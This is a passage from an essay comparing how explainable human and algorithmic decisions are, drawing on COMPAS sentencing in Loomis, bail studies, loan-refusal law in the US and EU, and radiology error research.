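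The argument about groups had some merit. Wisconsin's own corrections department explains that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision will get a medium or high score for risk of violence, even if he has never committed a violent offence. The court answered that a judge also considers everything else about the defendant.

The court therefore allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores within limits. A judge may not use a score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also state other factors that independently support the sentence. Every report that includes a COMPAS assessment must carry written warnings, including that the weights are secret, that some studies suggest the program may rate too many minority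 offenders as high-risk, and that nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population. Chief Justice Roggensack added that a judge may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it.

The warnings do not make the program less opaque, because a judge who learns that the weights are secret still cannot tell whether a particular defendant's score is too high. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law-journal article, argues that the court failed to protect defendants' right to due process. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the program's developer says he did not design it for sentencing. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017 (SCOTUSblog, *Loomis v. Wisconsin*).

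### What the judge said about his own decision

Loomis lost partly because the sentencing judge said at a later hearing that without COMPAS "the sentence would have been exactly the same". The Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight.

At the original hearing, however, the judge had named the risk assessment among his reasons. He later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it. Both may be true, since the crime and Loomis's record may have been enough to rule out probation. But he made the later claim while defending his own sentence. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were also sure, wrongly, that the position of the stockings had made no difference to them. Their mistake does not show that the judge was wrong, but nobody could test his claim by having him sentence Loomis again without the score.

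The judge said even less about the shooting. He found Loomis's account "inconsistent with the facts" and the state's version more consistent with them. He did not identify those facts in that remark, but the higher court treated it as a proper assessment of credibility.

Appeal courts give sentencing judges a good deal of freedom. In Wisconsin, a judge must explain the sentence, and an appeal court can intervene if the explanation is missing, contradicts the record or depends on an improper factor. But the defendant has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge relied on an improper factor. Appeal courts also presume that a sentence is reasonable, partly because the trial judge was best placed to observe the defendant's demeanour, though what the judge inferred from it may never appear in the transcript.

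An earlier Wisconsin case shows how hard this is to prove. A judge had criticised a defendant named Harris for being unemployed while his child's mother worked, and Harris claimed the judge had punished him for being a stay-at-home father. The state's highest court upheld the sentence. It found that he was not his daughter's main carer, and that the judge's remarks were reasonably connected to proper sentencing factors. That connection shows that the sentence could be justified, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the judge would have said the same to a mother.

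Juries explain less than judges do. A criminal jury in the United States normally announces only whether the defendant is guilty, and jurors may not later testify about their deliberations to overturn the verdict, with narrow exceptions. A similar rule protects senior officials. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the US Supreme Court said a lower court should not have let lawyers question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he had studied the evidence and reached his conclusions. It compared him to a judge, who cannot be questioned that way. Courts do allow such questioning of officials when there is strong evidence of bad faith.

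These rules have reasonable purposes, such as letting jurors speak freely and stopping every losing party from having the decision-maker questioned. They also mean that some of the opacity of human decisions is as deliberate as Northpointe's. A court could ask the letting officer under oath why she refused an applicant, but it would rarely ask a juror or a judge to explain a decision.

### Testing judges on bail

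Soon after an arrest, an American judge has to decide whether the defendant will await trial at home or in jail. A sentence may serve several purposes, including punishment and deterrence, but the bail decision is supposed to depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or commit another crime. Researchers can therefore compare judges' decisions with what released defendants went on to do.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, made this comparison with cases from New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model to predict risk from information the judges also had at the hearing. The model consisted of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones.

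The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Judges may react to something missing from the data, such as a threat made in court. Then the jailed defendants could have been more dangerous than released defendants with identical records, and a model that treated the two groups alike would make the judges' decisions look worse than they were.

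Two members of the team, Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan, later cited the study as evidence that judges systematically misjudge risk. They also cited its finding that a model that only predicts what judges will do can decide better than the judges, because judges are inconsistent. Suppose a judge usually releases people accused of petty theft but jails a few on bad days. A model of that judge learns the usual policy without the exceptions made on bad days.

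Later research on New York City had similar results. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of judges there make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct, according to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*. Other research suggests that judges give too much weight to the charge that led to the arrest. A judge who says she jailed someone because the charge was serious may therefore be explaining her decision accurately, even though the charge was a worse guide to risk than she thought. She could not discover this by examining her own reasoning, because she would have to compare hundreds of her decisions with their outcomes.

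### What judges may see in a face

Studies have also linked judges' decisions to things no judge would offer as a reason, such as the weather, a loss by the judge's favourite football team and whether the hearing falls on the defendant's birthday. In each case, a researcher first had to suspect the influence. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, tried to find influences nobody had suspected.

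They used arrest records from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, from January 2017 to January 2020, and the sheriff's photographs of the defendants. They trained their models on 22,696 cases and tested them on another 9,604, in which judges had jailed 23.3% of defendants. They left 19,009 more cases untouched until a journal had accepted the paper, then checked their main findings on those.

One model predicted the judge's decision from the charge, criminal record, age and sex. A second was a neural network that saw only the photograph. To measure accuracy, the researchers calculated how often a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen jailed defendant than to a randomly chosen released one. Guessing would succeed 50% of the time. The two models combined succeeded 78% of the time, and the photograph alone 62.5%. The share of the combined model's improvement over guessing that the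 photograph achieved alone was therefore

(62.5 − 50) ÷ (78 − 50) = 44.6%

Another common measure puts the share at about 27%. The network used defendants' faces to rate how likely they were to be jailed. Judges jailed the quarter it rated most likely 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter it rated least likely. By comparison, the gap between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was 4.8 points. Race, skin colour, age, sex and the facial traits psychologists had already studied did not account for the network's success.

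The researchers now had a model of the judges that was nearly as opaque as the judges. To find out which features affected the network's predictions, they generated artificial faces and altered each one to change its predicted chance of jail as much as possible while keeping the face otherwise similar. They showed the resulting pairs to people recruited online, who guessed which face had the higher predicted chance of jail. With practice and feedback, they were right nearly 70% of the time. When the researchers asked what differed between the faces, many said that one person looked better groomed. The researchers then made new pairs that matched on grooming, and the most useful answer was that one face was heavier or fuller.

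Other volunteers rated the real photographs for these two features. Judges had jailed the least well-groomed quarter of defendants 5.5 percentage points more often than the best-groomed quarter, and the quarter with the thinnest faces 7 percentage points more often than the quarter with the fullest.

Ludwig and Mullainathan also asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide whom to jail. The staff mentioned criminal records and judges' misunderstandings of the law, but nothing about appearance except race. Yet when they saw pairs of photographs and guessed which defendant a judge would jail, they were about as accurate as the network. Even afterwards, only a few mentioned grooming, and only one mentioned something like a heavy face. They could apparently respond to a pattern in the judges' behaviour without being able to describe it, much as the readers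 of the job applicant's file misreported what had affected their ratings.

The judges may have had good reason to respond to faces if appearance predicts risk. The researchers tested this with the released defendants. For risk to explain the whole effect, the network's face score would have had to be almost twice as strongly related to rearrest as it was. The relation could have been stronger among the jailed defendants, but to explain the whole effect it would have had to be nearly five times as strong as among those released. The researchers tentatively concluded that the judges were making an error, but added that rearrest is an imperfect measure because police may react to faces too.

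The evidence that grooming itself matters is fairly weak. Its estimated effect fell by about half when the researchers accounted for facial fullness, demographics, known facial traits and people's guesses. Grooming and facial fullness together explained less than 1% of the variation in the judges' decisions, and the researchers did not claim to have shown that either feature causes judges to jail people. In a separate experiment, members of the public playing the judge were more likely to jail a defendant when a randomly altered photograph made him look less well-groomed or thinner in the face, but real judges may behave differently.

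The study did not compare its results with the reasons the judges gave in these cases. It suggests that such reasons would leave out the defendant's appearance, since a judge who jails an untidy man will cite his record and the charge. Those reasons may be true even if his appearance made the difference between jail and release. Smith and Miller's objection limits how the man can use the finding. Even if judges as a group jail more people who look untidy, he cannot show that he would have been released if he had looked tidier.

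### Whether institutions can make up for opaque minds

In *AI, Explainability and Public Reason* (2021), the philosopher Jocelyn Maclure accepts that individual minds are opaque but denies that this settles the comparison with machines. Courts offset the opacity of a single judge by requiring public reasons that the parties can dispute, and by allowing a higher court to reverse the decision. On this view, critics should compare machines with the whole institution, not with one unaided human brain.

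Loomis's case supports part of this. Because the judge had to state his reasons, Loomis could identify the judge's treatment of the shooting charges as a possible error and ask a higher court to consider it. During the plea proceedings, the judge had also misstated the law on dismissed charges, then corrected himself after a break to read the relevant precedent. A score on a bar chart doesn't include reasoning that can be challenged or corrected in this way.

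The findings about faces are a reason not to rely on review alone. An appeal court reads the transcript, which won't show a judge's reaction to an untidy defendant unless the judge mentions it. Institutions are much better at correcting bad arguments than at correcting influences that no one states. The safeguards are also uneven, since bail hearings may last only a few minutes and juries give no reasons for their verdicts.

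A scored decision could have many of the same safeguards. *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (Scantamburlo, Charlesworth and Cristianini, 2018) argues that a legitimate system gives the public a rational basis for trust and a real ability to exercise distrust. For machine decisions, the paper would require evidence of how the system reached a decision and evidence that its operators used it under the conditions it was designed for. In Loomis's case, COMPAS failed the first requirement because of the trade secret. It had trouble with the second because Northpointe had designed it for corrections and Wisconsin had not tested it on its own offenders.

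Wisconsin could have met both requirements by using a different program, publishing its formula, testing it locally and letting the defence recalculate the score with corrected answers. Loomis could then have argued that arrests should not count because an arrest is not a conviction. If a court had agreed, the state could have changed the formula for every later defendant, whereas a court would find it much harder to remove a judge's dislike of untidy men.

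However, a formula cannot take account of an argument that its designers did not anticipate. If a defendant has just become the only carer for a sick parent, a judge can consider that when sentencing, but it affects a COMPAS score only if one of the questions covers it. Wisconsin's corrections department expects its staff to disagree with a risk score in about 10% of cases because of circumstances like these. The score is therefore easiest to use in court as evidence for a judge who has to give reasons.

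Even then, the judge can protect the score from review by saying that it made no difference. Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the program's strengths and weaknesses on the record, which would help. Requiring the judge to write down a provisional sentence before opening the risk assessment would be a stronger safeguard. If the final sentence were longer, the defendant would have evidence that the score had mattered.

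### Real reasons or good reasons

Maclure's argument doesn't specify what kind of reasons an institution has to provide. In *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, a 2023 article about government agencies, Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that giving people adequate reasons is part of respecting them as agents. They think there is a moral loss when an agency uses predictions that nobody can understand or verify independently, although greater accuracy may sometimes justify it. They also fear that as such predictions spread, people will find public life in general harder to understand.

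In their view, administrative law is concerned with *motivating* reasons, those the official actually took into account. They deny that human beings are black boxes in this respect. People regularly ask officials why they made a prediction, accept the answers as the officials' real reasons and criticise the decision on that basis. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they think it does not matter that the chemistry of the official's brain remains hidden.

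In *Why AI's lack of motivation doesn't preclude legal explainability*, Slosser and Olsen (2025) agree that brain chemistry is irrelevant but think personal motives are too. An official's real motive may have nothing to do with what legally supports the decision. The law requires good *justifying* reasons, and these belong to the institution. When someone asks a tax officer to explain an assessment, the officer has to show how the tax rules apply, not describe a train of thought. If a machine can produce legal reasons as good as a person's, it does not matter that it has no motives. Slosser and Olsen suggest something like a Turing test, which the machine passes if its reasons hold up as well as a person's.

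Sarid and Ben-Zvi are too confident that an official's answer reveals the real reasons for a decision. People usually accept such answers, but the experiments on confabulation show that this is poor evidence that the answers are true. The bail research raises the same doubt about the reasons judges give.

Slosser and Olsen's account has a different problem, because whether a decision is lawful sometimes depends on what moved the decision-maker. In Wisconsin, a defendant has a right not to be sentenced because of race. A judge could give a black defendant four years because of his race and then write an opinion that would support four years for anyone. The sentence would be unlawful even though the opinion contained all the justifying reasons that Slosser and Olsen ask for.

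Slosser and Olsen could answer that institutions should guard against such cases, and they do say that legal systems need protection against persuasive but false explanations. But if the danger is that an explanation misrepresents why a decision was made, somebody has to investigate what caused the decision as well as its legal quality. The best position seems to lie between the two papers, requiring both a good justification for a legal decision and some way to detect whether a forbidden factor produced it.

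A machine could meet the second condition more easily than a judge, because its operator can rerun a file with only the defendant's race changed. Outsiders can also look for bias in a program's results, as ProPublica did without knowing the COMPAS formula. ProPublica analyzed data on about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that the program was far more likely to overestimate the risk of black defendants than of white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

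Sarid and Ben-Zvi can accept much of this, because their criticism excludes any model whose predictions can be traced to the steps that produced them. Although they give bail predictions as an example of the problem, they would have few worries about a published formula with four factors. They would still criticize the use of a large network whose operator can offer only a well-written justification.

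### The judge and the score compared

Nobody can inspect how a judge weighs a defendant's record. The owner of COMPAS could let people inspect its formula, so COMPAS does better in principle on the first of the four questions, but that didn't help Loomis.

The second question is whether the stated reasons match the causes. The judge gave several plausible reasons, but nobody could verify how much each one influenced the decision. The COMPAS report showed Loomis's risk scores as three bars, along with a list of answers. According to Northpointe's guide, the scores depend largely on criminal history and make limited use of facts such as drug use and criminal associates. This is probably true, but it is too general to explain why Loomis scored as high as he did.

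A defendant would have difficulty predicting either a judge's decision or a risk score. *A general approach for predicting the behavior of the Supreme Court* describes a model that correctly predicted 70.2% of the court's case outcomes over nearly two centuries, but over the past century it did only about 5% better than a simple baseline. That study and the North Carolina study based their predictions on facts about the cases, not judges' explanations, so they don't show how useful those explanations are. A fixed formula gives the same score for the same answers, but COMPAS also depends on an interview. A 2007 review for California's prison authorities found no sound evidence that different assessors would rate the same person consistently. Other studies found better agreement when the same people were assessed again.

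Loomis could dispute the judge's reasoning on appeal, though he lost. He could challenge the score only by correcting factual errors in the assessment or offering evidence against its result. In this respect, the score was more opaque to him than the judge's reasoning. That was a matter of policy, since a court could have allowed COMPAS only if its formula was disclosed. Loomis could then have tested how each answer in his file affected the score. A court order could not have made a similar test of the judge possible, for example to find out whether the judge would have believed him if he had been better groomed.

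## A refused loan: the loan officer, the scoring model and the law

Banks have long refused loans on the basis of either an officer's judgment or a score. American federal law requires them to give the main reasons for a refusal in both cases. European data protection law gives people extra rights when a machine decides alone. This is a legal double standard, because an applicant turned down by a program can demand more from the bank than one turned down by an officer for the same loan.

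### The same duty for officers and models

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids American lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give her specific reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. It cannot just write that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score. The second housing association's letter, with its score of 4.5 and pass mark of 5, would break this rule if the association were refusing a loan.

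The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rule, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The explanation must be faithful, so a good justification that played no part in the refusal would not qualify. If a model made the decision, the lender may name only factors that the model scored and must not omit a main one. If an officer decided, the reasons must relate to the parts of the applicant's record that the officer actually reviewed. When a score falls in a grey band between approval and refusal and an officer then refuses the loan, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review.

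The duty to give reasons is the same for officers and models, but it is limited. A lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's was too short. The comments advise that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. They also require a lender to disclose a factor such as the age of her car, even if she cannot see what it has to do with repaying a loan.

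The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that they owed specific reasons even when their models were too complex for them to interpret, and that they could not use an algorithm that left them unable to give them. A 2023 circular warned them not to tick the nearest reason on the agency's sample form if it was not the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both among the documents the agency withdrew on 12 May 2025. The agency said that the withdrawals were not necessarily final but that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime, according to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*. Regulation B and its comments still contain the duty to give reasons, so a bank that uses a neural network owes the same accurate reasons as before, though it has less cause to expect a federal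 agency to enforce that duty.

The CFPB has also removed a way of challenging a model without understanding it. Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", under which a neutral-looking criterion could be unlawful because it harmed one group more than another. A rule published in April 2026 abolished the test from 21 July. The National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* explains that a neutral criterion now breaks the Act only if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy, intending to favour or disadvantage a group. Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* points out that the rule does not affect state law or the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that two organisations challenged the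 agency's changes to Regulation B in a Massachusetts federal court on 29 October.

A trained model can pick up a proxy that nobody intended. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve warned that rent and employment records may act as proxies in lending, according to *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026). A letter that gives "rental history" as the reason for a refusal could be accurate, and the applicant would still not know that the factor worked against people of her ethnic group. Only a comparison of many applicants would reveal this, and federal law now gives such comparisons much less weight outside mortgages.

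### A refusal worked through with numbers

Suppose a bank scores applicants for a personal loan on four factors:

score = 20 × (monthly income in thousands of dollars) + 5 × (years in present job) − 15 × (missed payments) − 0.5 × (percentage of credit card limit in use)

The pass mark is 50. The applicant earns $3,000 a month, has been in her job for two years, has missed one payment and is using 40% of her card limit. She scores 60 + 10 − 15 − 20 = 35, so the bank refuses her and has to work out its main reasons.

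Under the official comments, the bank can look for the factors on which her points fell furthest below the average, either for people who only just passed or for all applicants. It can also use other methods that produce similar results. The averages here are invented, like the rest of the example.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
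| Income | 60 | 66 | 84 |
| Years in job | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Missed payments | −15 | −6 | −9 |
| Card limit in use | −20 | −28 | −25 |
| Total | 35 | 52 | 65 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 10 points behind on her time in the job, 9 on missed payments and 6 on income. Compared with everyone, she is 24 points behind on income, 6 on missed payments and 5 on her time in the job. A bank that gives two reasons would write "length of employment and missed payments" if it used the first comparison and "income and missed payments" if it used the second. Both letters would describe the model accurately. They differ because the main reasons depend on whom she is compared with, and the bank is free to choose the comparison.

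A counterfactual explanation does not depend on these averages. She was 15 points short, and any one of the following would have brought her to exactly 50:

- an income of $3,750 a month instead of $3,000
- five years in her job instead of two
- no missed payment
- 10% of her card limit in use instead of 40%

Neither letter mentions her credit card, because she does better than average on that factor. Yet paying down the card may be the easiest change for her to make. If her limit is $5,000, she owes $2,000 and would pass after paying off $1,500.

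The counterfactual can also leave errors in the bank's data hidden. If the bank told her only about the card, she would not discover that it had recorded a missed payment that never happened. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, describe a distinction in the research between seeking recourse, which means assuming the decision was right and finding out what the person could change, and appealing, which means correcting a decision based on faulty data. She needs the list of changes to seek recourse, but to appeal she needs the list of factors and the figures the bank used.

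Anyone can calculate these alternatives on paper if the model has only four weights, but for a neural network the bank would have to run altered copies of her file through the model. Either way, the answer holds only for the model used that day, and the bank may retrain it before she has saved $1,500.

### Checking "insufficient income"

Suppose a loan officer reviews the same file, refuses the loan and gives "insufficient income" as the reason. The rule requires his reason to be accurate, as it does the model's, but nobody can check it by rerunning his decision with an income of $3,750.

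Loan officers sometimes simply "know" that a borrower is a bad risk and then have to think harder to work out how they know, according to an article for bank staff on BankersOnline. Nisbett and Wilson would expect the officer to settle on a reason that sounds plausible, and low income is an obvious one for refusing a loan. The officer may not write the refusal letter himself. According to the same article, clerks who fill in the notices have trouble telling what an officer was thinking unless he wrote it down clearly.

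Some false reasons are easy to catch. Bank examiners have found notices that gave "insufficient collateral" as the reason when the customer had asked for an unsecured loan, which needs no collateral. "Insufficient income" would be harder to catch if it were false, because the officer did look at her income and it was below average. The bank could check whether he had written notes before deciding, and whether it had a minimum income for loans of this size. If a written policy set the minimum at $3,500, his reason would be credible, and she would know what to expect if she applied again.

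If there is no policy, an examiner could compare the loan officer's other decisions. Suppose he recently handled 40 similar applications from people earning between $2,800 and $3,200 a month. If he refused 38, income probably counted, but if he approved 30, income can hardly have been enough on its own to justify a refusal. He may reply that $3,000 was too little for someone with a missed payment, and only five of the 40 may have had one. He may add that the applicant was new to her job, which may leave no comparable files. Each reasonable qualification leaves fewer cases to compare, and after two or three his explanation is almost impossible to refute.

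The bank could also slip the loan officer invented applications that differ only in income. That would be a fair test of his habits, but it would not show why he refused this applicant, and he might behave better if he suspected a test. The reason given in the model's letter is easier to check, because an examiner can rerun her file with a higher income and see whether the decision changes.

The officer is therefore more opaque than this model on three of the four questions. No one can inspect his process, his stated reason can only be tested indirectly, and "insufficient income" without a figure is a poor guide to his next decision. He may do better on the fourth question, because if the applicant tells him she starts a better-paid job next month, he can take that into account immediately, whereas the model has no input for it.

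Outsiders will have less data for such comparisons in small business lending. In May 2026 the CFPB dropped reasons for refusal and other items from the data that lenders must report on these loans, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements*.

### Europe's extra rights against a machine

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Even then, a refused loan applicant can usually insist on human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 lets her demand "meaningful information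 about the logic involved".

An applicant has neither set of rights if an officer refuses her loan without any such processing. She may be able to see and correct the data the bank holds about her, but the GDPR does not entitle her to the officer's reasoning.

A great deal depends on who made the decision, and lenders and credit agencies can each say the other made it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), a German woman known as OQ was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but would not reveal the factors or their weights, which it called trade secrets. It also argued that the lender had made the decision.

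The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the applicant no explanation, and the bank generally wouldn't have the information to give one.

This stops a bank from avoiding Article 22 by having an employee approve every decision based on the score. But when an officer weighs the score alongside his own impression, the applicant's claim to the special rights becomes weaker the more he relies on that impression, even though it may be the most opaque part of the decision.

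In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU considered what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her finances too weak. When she asked how the agency had reached her score, it replied that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The Vienna court saw clear signs that the agency's account of its assessment was false, because the information it gave her suggested that she had very good credit.

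An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted CK to receive the data used, the mathematical formula, her value on each factor and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could verify this information.

The CJEU held that CK was entitled to a shorter explanation, covering "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a form she could understand. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step would be enough, and the system's complexity did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The court suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough, telling her how far different data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain why the result it had sent her differed from the one that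 led to her being refused the contract.

A short explanation is easier to use but harder to verify, which is why the expert's list included other people's scores. The court ruled that if a company claims an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied requests like hers when trade secrets were at stake. Loomis had no comparable way to obtain the weights behind his risk score.

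### Article 86 and its uncertain start

The word "solely" matters less under the EU's AI Act. Article 86 lets a person ask the organisation that used a listed high-risk AI system to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of the decision. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. The person keeps this right even if an officer made the final decision using the system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, and the article applies only where EU law does not already give her such a right.

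It is not clear when this right begins for a loan applicant. An amendment that came into force in July 2026 postponed the rules for this kind of high-risk system from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists credit assessment among the postponed uses. But the timetable in Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date for provisions that did not yet apply. Article 86 is among the Act's remedies, outside the chapter on high-risk systems, so on a literal reading it already applies. A bank could still argue that its model will not legally count as high-risk until the postponed rules take effect. Unless a court or regulator settles the question sooner, an applicant would be unwise to rely on Article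 86 before December 2027.

| Who refused the loan | US notice rule | GDPR special rights | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer alone | Applies | Do not apply | Does not apply |
| An officer using a score | Applies | Apply if the officer draws strongly on the score | Applies, once in force for credit scoring |
| A model alone | Applies | Apply | Applies only if other EU law gives no such right |

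### Whether the double standard is fair

The CJEU bases the extra rights on "the particular risks" of automated processing, including discrimination and errors. These risks are real, but a loan officer can also discriminate or misread a payslip. The stakes don't explain the difference either, since CK had special rights over a phone contract of €10 a month, while someone refused a mortgage by a loan officer may have none. If standards should depend on the stakes, as Zerilli and colleagues propose, the GDPR should give the mortgage applicant the stronger rights.

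A better defence is that a lender can explain more when a model decides. A bank that uses a scorecard can say exactly what would have changed the result, whereas an officer asked to explain the procedure he "actually applied" might sincerely give a plausible but false account. That is a good reason not to demand a counterfactual explanation from him, but a weak reason to demand no explanation at all, since American law already requires specific reasons for officers' refusals too. The fairest arrangement would probably combine the two laws, requiring specific reasons for every refusal and a tested counterfactual wherever the lender can rerun the decision.

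Colorado is moving towards such a combination. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that, from 1 January 2027, banks there must disclose when they use AI in decisions about customers, show them all the data it used to refuse a loan and give them a way to correct mistakes. The state's detailed rules extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A Colorado applicant refused by a model will then have these rights in addition to the federal right to a notice, while one refused by an officer will have only the notice.

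### Enough to plan by

These laws give the applicant different things partly because people disagree about why she should get an explanation. Vaassen (2022), in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, argues that she needs one to have control over her own life. People prepare for important decisions by studying, saving or driving carefully, and they cannot prepare if they cannot find out what affects the decision.

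Vaassen imagines a program called GOV-1 that selects candidates for every government job. No person or rival program would choose better. It is fair, people trust it, and a rejected candidate can have her application reconsidered by other means. But nobody knows how it weighs the answers on its questionnaire, so a student who hopes for a government career cannot tell whether to work for higher marks or join an exchange programme. Accuracy, fairness and a right of appeal do not help her choose. Vaassen adds that it makes little sense to hold her responsible for failing when she could not have known what to do.

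By this argument, a good explanation should identify changes that reliably make a difference, and leave out the inner workings of the system and quirks that affect hardly anyone. It should also offer several options, because the smallest change on paper may not be the easiest for a particular person. Someone without savings, for example, might find it easier to take a better-paid job than to pay off $1,500.

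Vaassen applies the same standard to people and machines, since an unexplained refusal from either gets in the way of an applicant's plans. Loan officers will find this standard hard to meet. He mentions selection committees that mark down candidates with foreign-sounding names because of an unconscious bias. An applicant who wants to plan needs to know about that pattern, but the committee will not mention it even when it explains its decision sincerely.

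When Vaassen wrote, he thought the GDPR gave people no right to an explanation of an individual decision. The court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* has since recognised that right, and the counterfactual explanation it suggested is close to what he wants. But the explanation still comes late for his purposes, because an applicant learns only after the refusal that her card balance mattered. If the bank had published its criteria, she might have paid off the balance before applying.

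She could also ask for more than the ability to plan. If a bank announced that it refuses everyone from one district, she would know that she had to move to get a loan, but the bank would still have treated her badly. Vaassen treats fairness as a separate concern, so this example does not refute him, but his argument cannot be a full account of what a lender owes.

### Due consideration

A lender can disclose everything and still not give an applicant the due consideration that Grant and colleagues think decision-makers owe.

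A bank can truthfully tell the applicant what counted against her without anyone having asked whether it should. Suppose a model marks her down because her car is 15 years old, and the bank tells her so in a letter. The letter meets the American rule, and she can act on it by buying a newer car. But perhaps nobody at the bank knows why old cars are associated with unpaid loans, or whether the association means anything for a woman who inherited her car and cycles to work.

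The duty to explain a refusal sets the same standard for officers and models, but it affects them differently. An officer who weighs a case carefully but describes his thinking badly has still considered the applicant, even though he has failed to explain himself. A bank that acts on a model it cannot interpret does not know which facts about her led to its decision, so the parity claim alone does not answer Grant and colleagues.

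A defender of scoring could say that a bank considers its applicants properly if it tests that each factor predicts repayment and lets staff depart from the score in unusual cases. That seems right for the scorecard with four factors, but less clearly so for a large network, where the bank may know only that the predictions are accurate overall. Individual attention can also harm applicants. If officers override an accurate model because of their impressions, they will refuse some people who would have repaid.

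The GDPR's right to human intervention looks like an attempt to secure this kind of attention after the decision. Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 responses to an Australian government paper on AI ethics, mostly from companies and academics, and found that respondents thought contesting an algorithm's decision needed the same processes as contesting a person's. They also report that guidance on the GDPR calls for an internal review but doesn't specify how the organisation should carry it out. If the reviewer sees only a score of 35 and a pass mark of 50, he will refuse the loan again. If he sees the four factors, and a letter from the applicant's previous lender confirming that the missed payment was the lender's mistake, he can correct the file and approve the loan.

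## Reading a medical scan: the radiologist and the neural network

A radiologist reads X-rays and other scans and tells the doctor who ordered them what they show. Neural networks can now read some of the same scans. A scan has no labelled facts like those in a tenancy file, so we would expect the decisions of both radiologists and networks to be harder to understand here.

Suppose a man with a cough has a chest X-ray. The radiologist reports a white patch at the base of his left lung and thinks he has pneumonia. The hospital's neural network outputs a 70% probability of pneumonia. The radiologist's report is more useful to a second doctor, who can look for the patch. But it doesn't show how she noticed the patch or what she overlooked.

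### A gorilla in the lungs

According to *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, radiologists recognise familiar patterns immediately and reason their way through unfamiliar ones, moving back and forth between the two approaches. A radiologist who recognises pneumonia at a glance can explain her reasons only afterwards.

Drew and colleagues (2013) showed that radiologists can look directly at something in a scan without noticing it. They asked 24 experienced radiologists to search five CT scans of the lungs for small lumps called nodules. Each scan was a stack of 100 to 500 images and contained about ten nodules. In the last scan, the researchers added a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, which faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report seeing it, although they spent an average of 5.8 seconds on those images. Eye tracking showed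 that 12 of the 20 had looked straight at it.

The experiment shows that a radiologist's honest account of a scan can leave out something very large. It does not show confabulation, because nobody had asked these radiologists to explain a decision and they had said nothing false about their reasons. Anyone who relied on the eye-tracking record instead would have wrongly concluded that those 12 had seen the gorilla.

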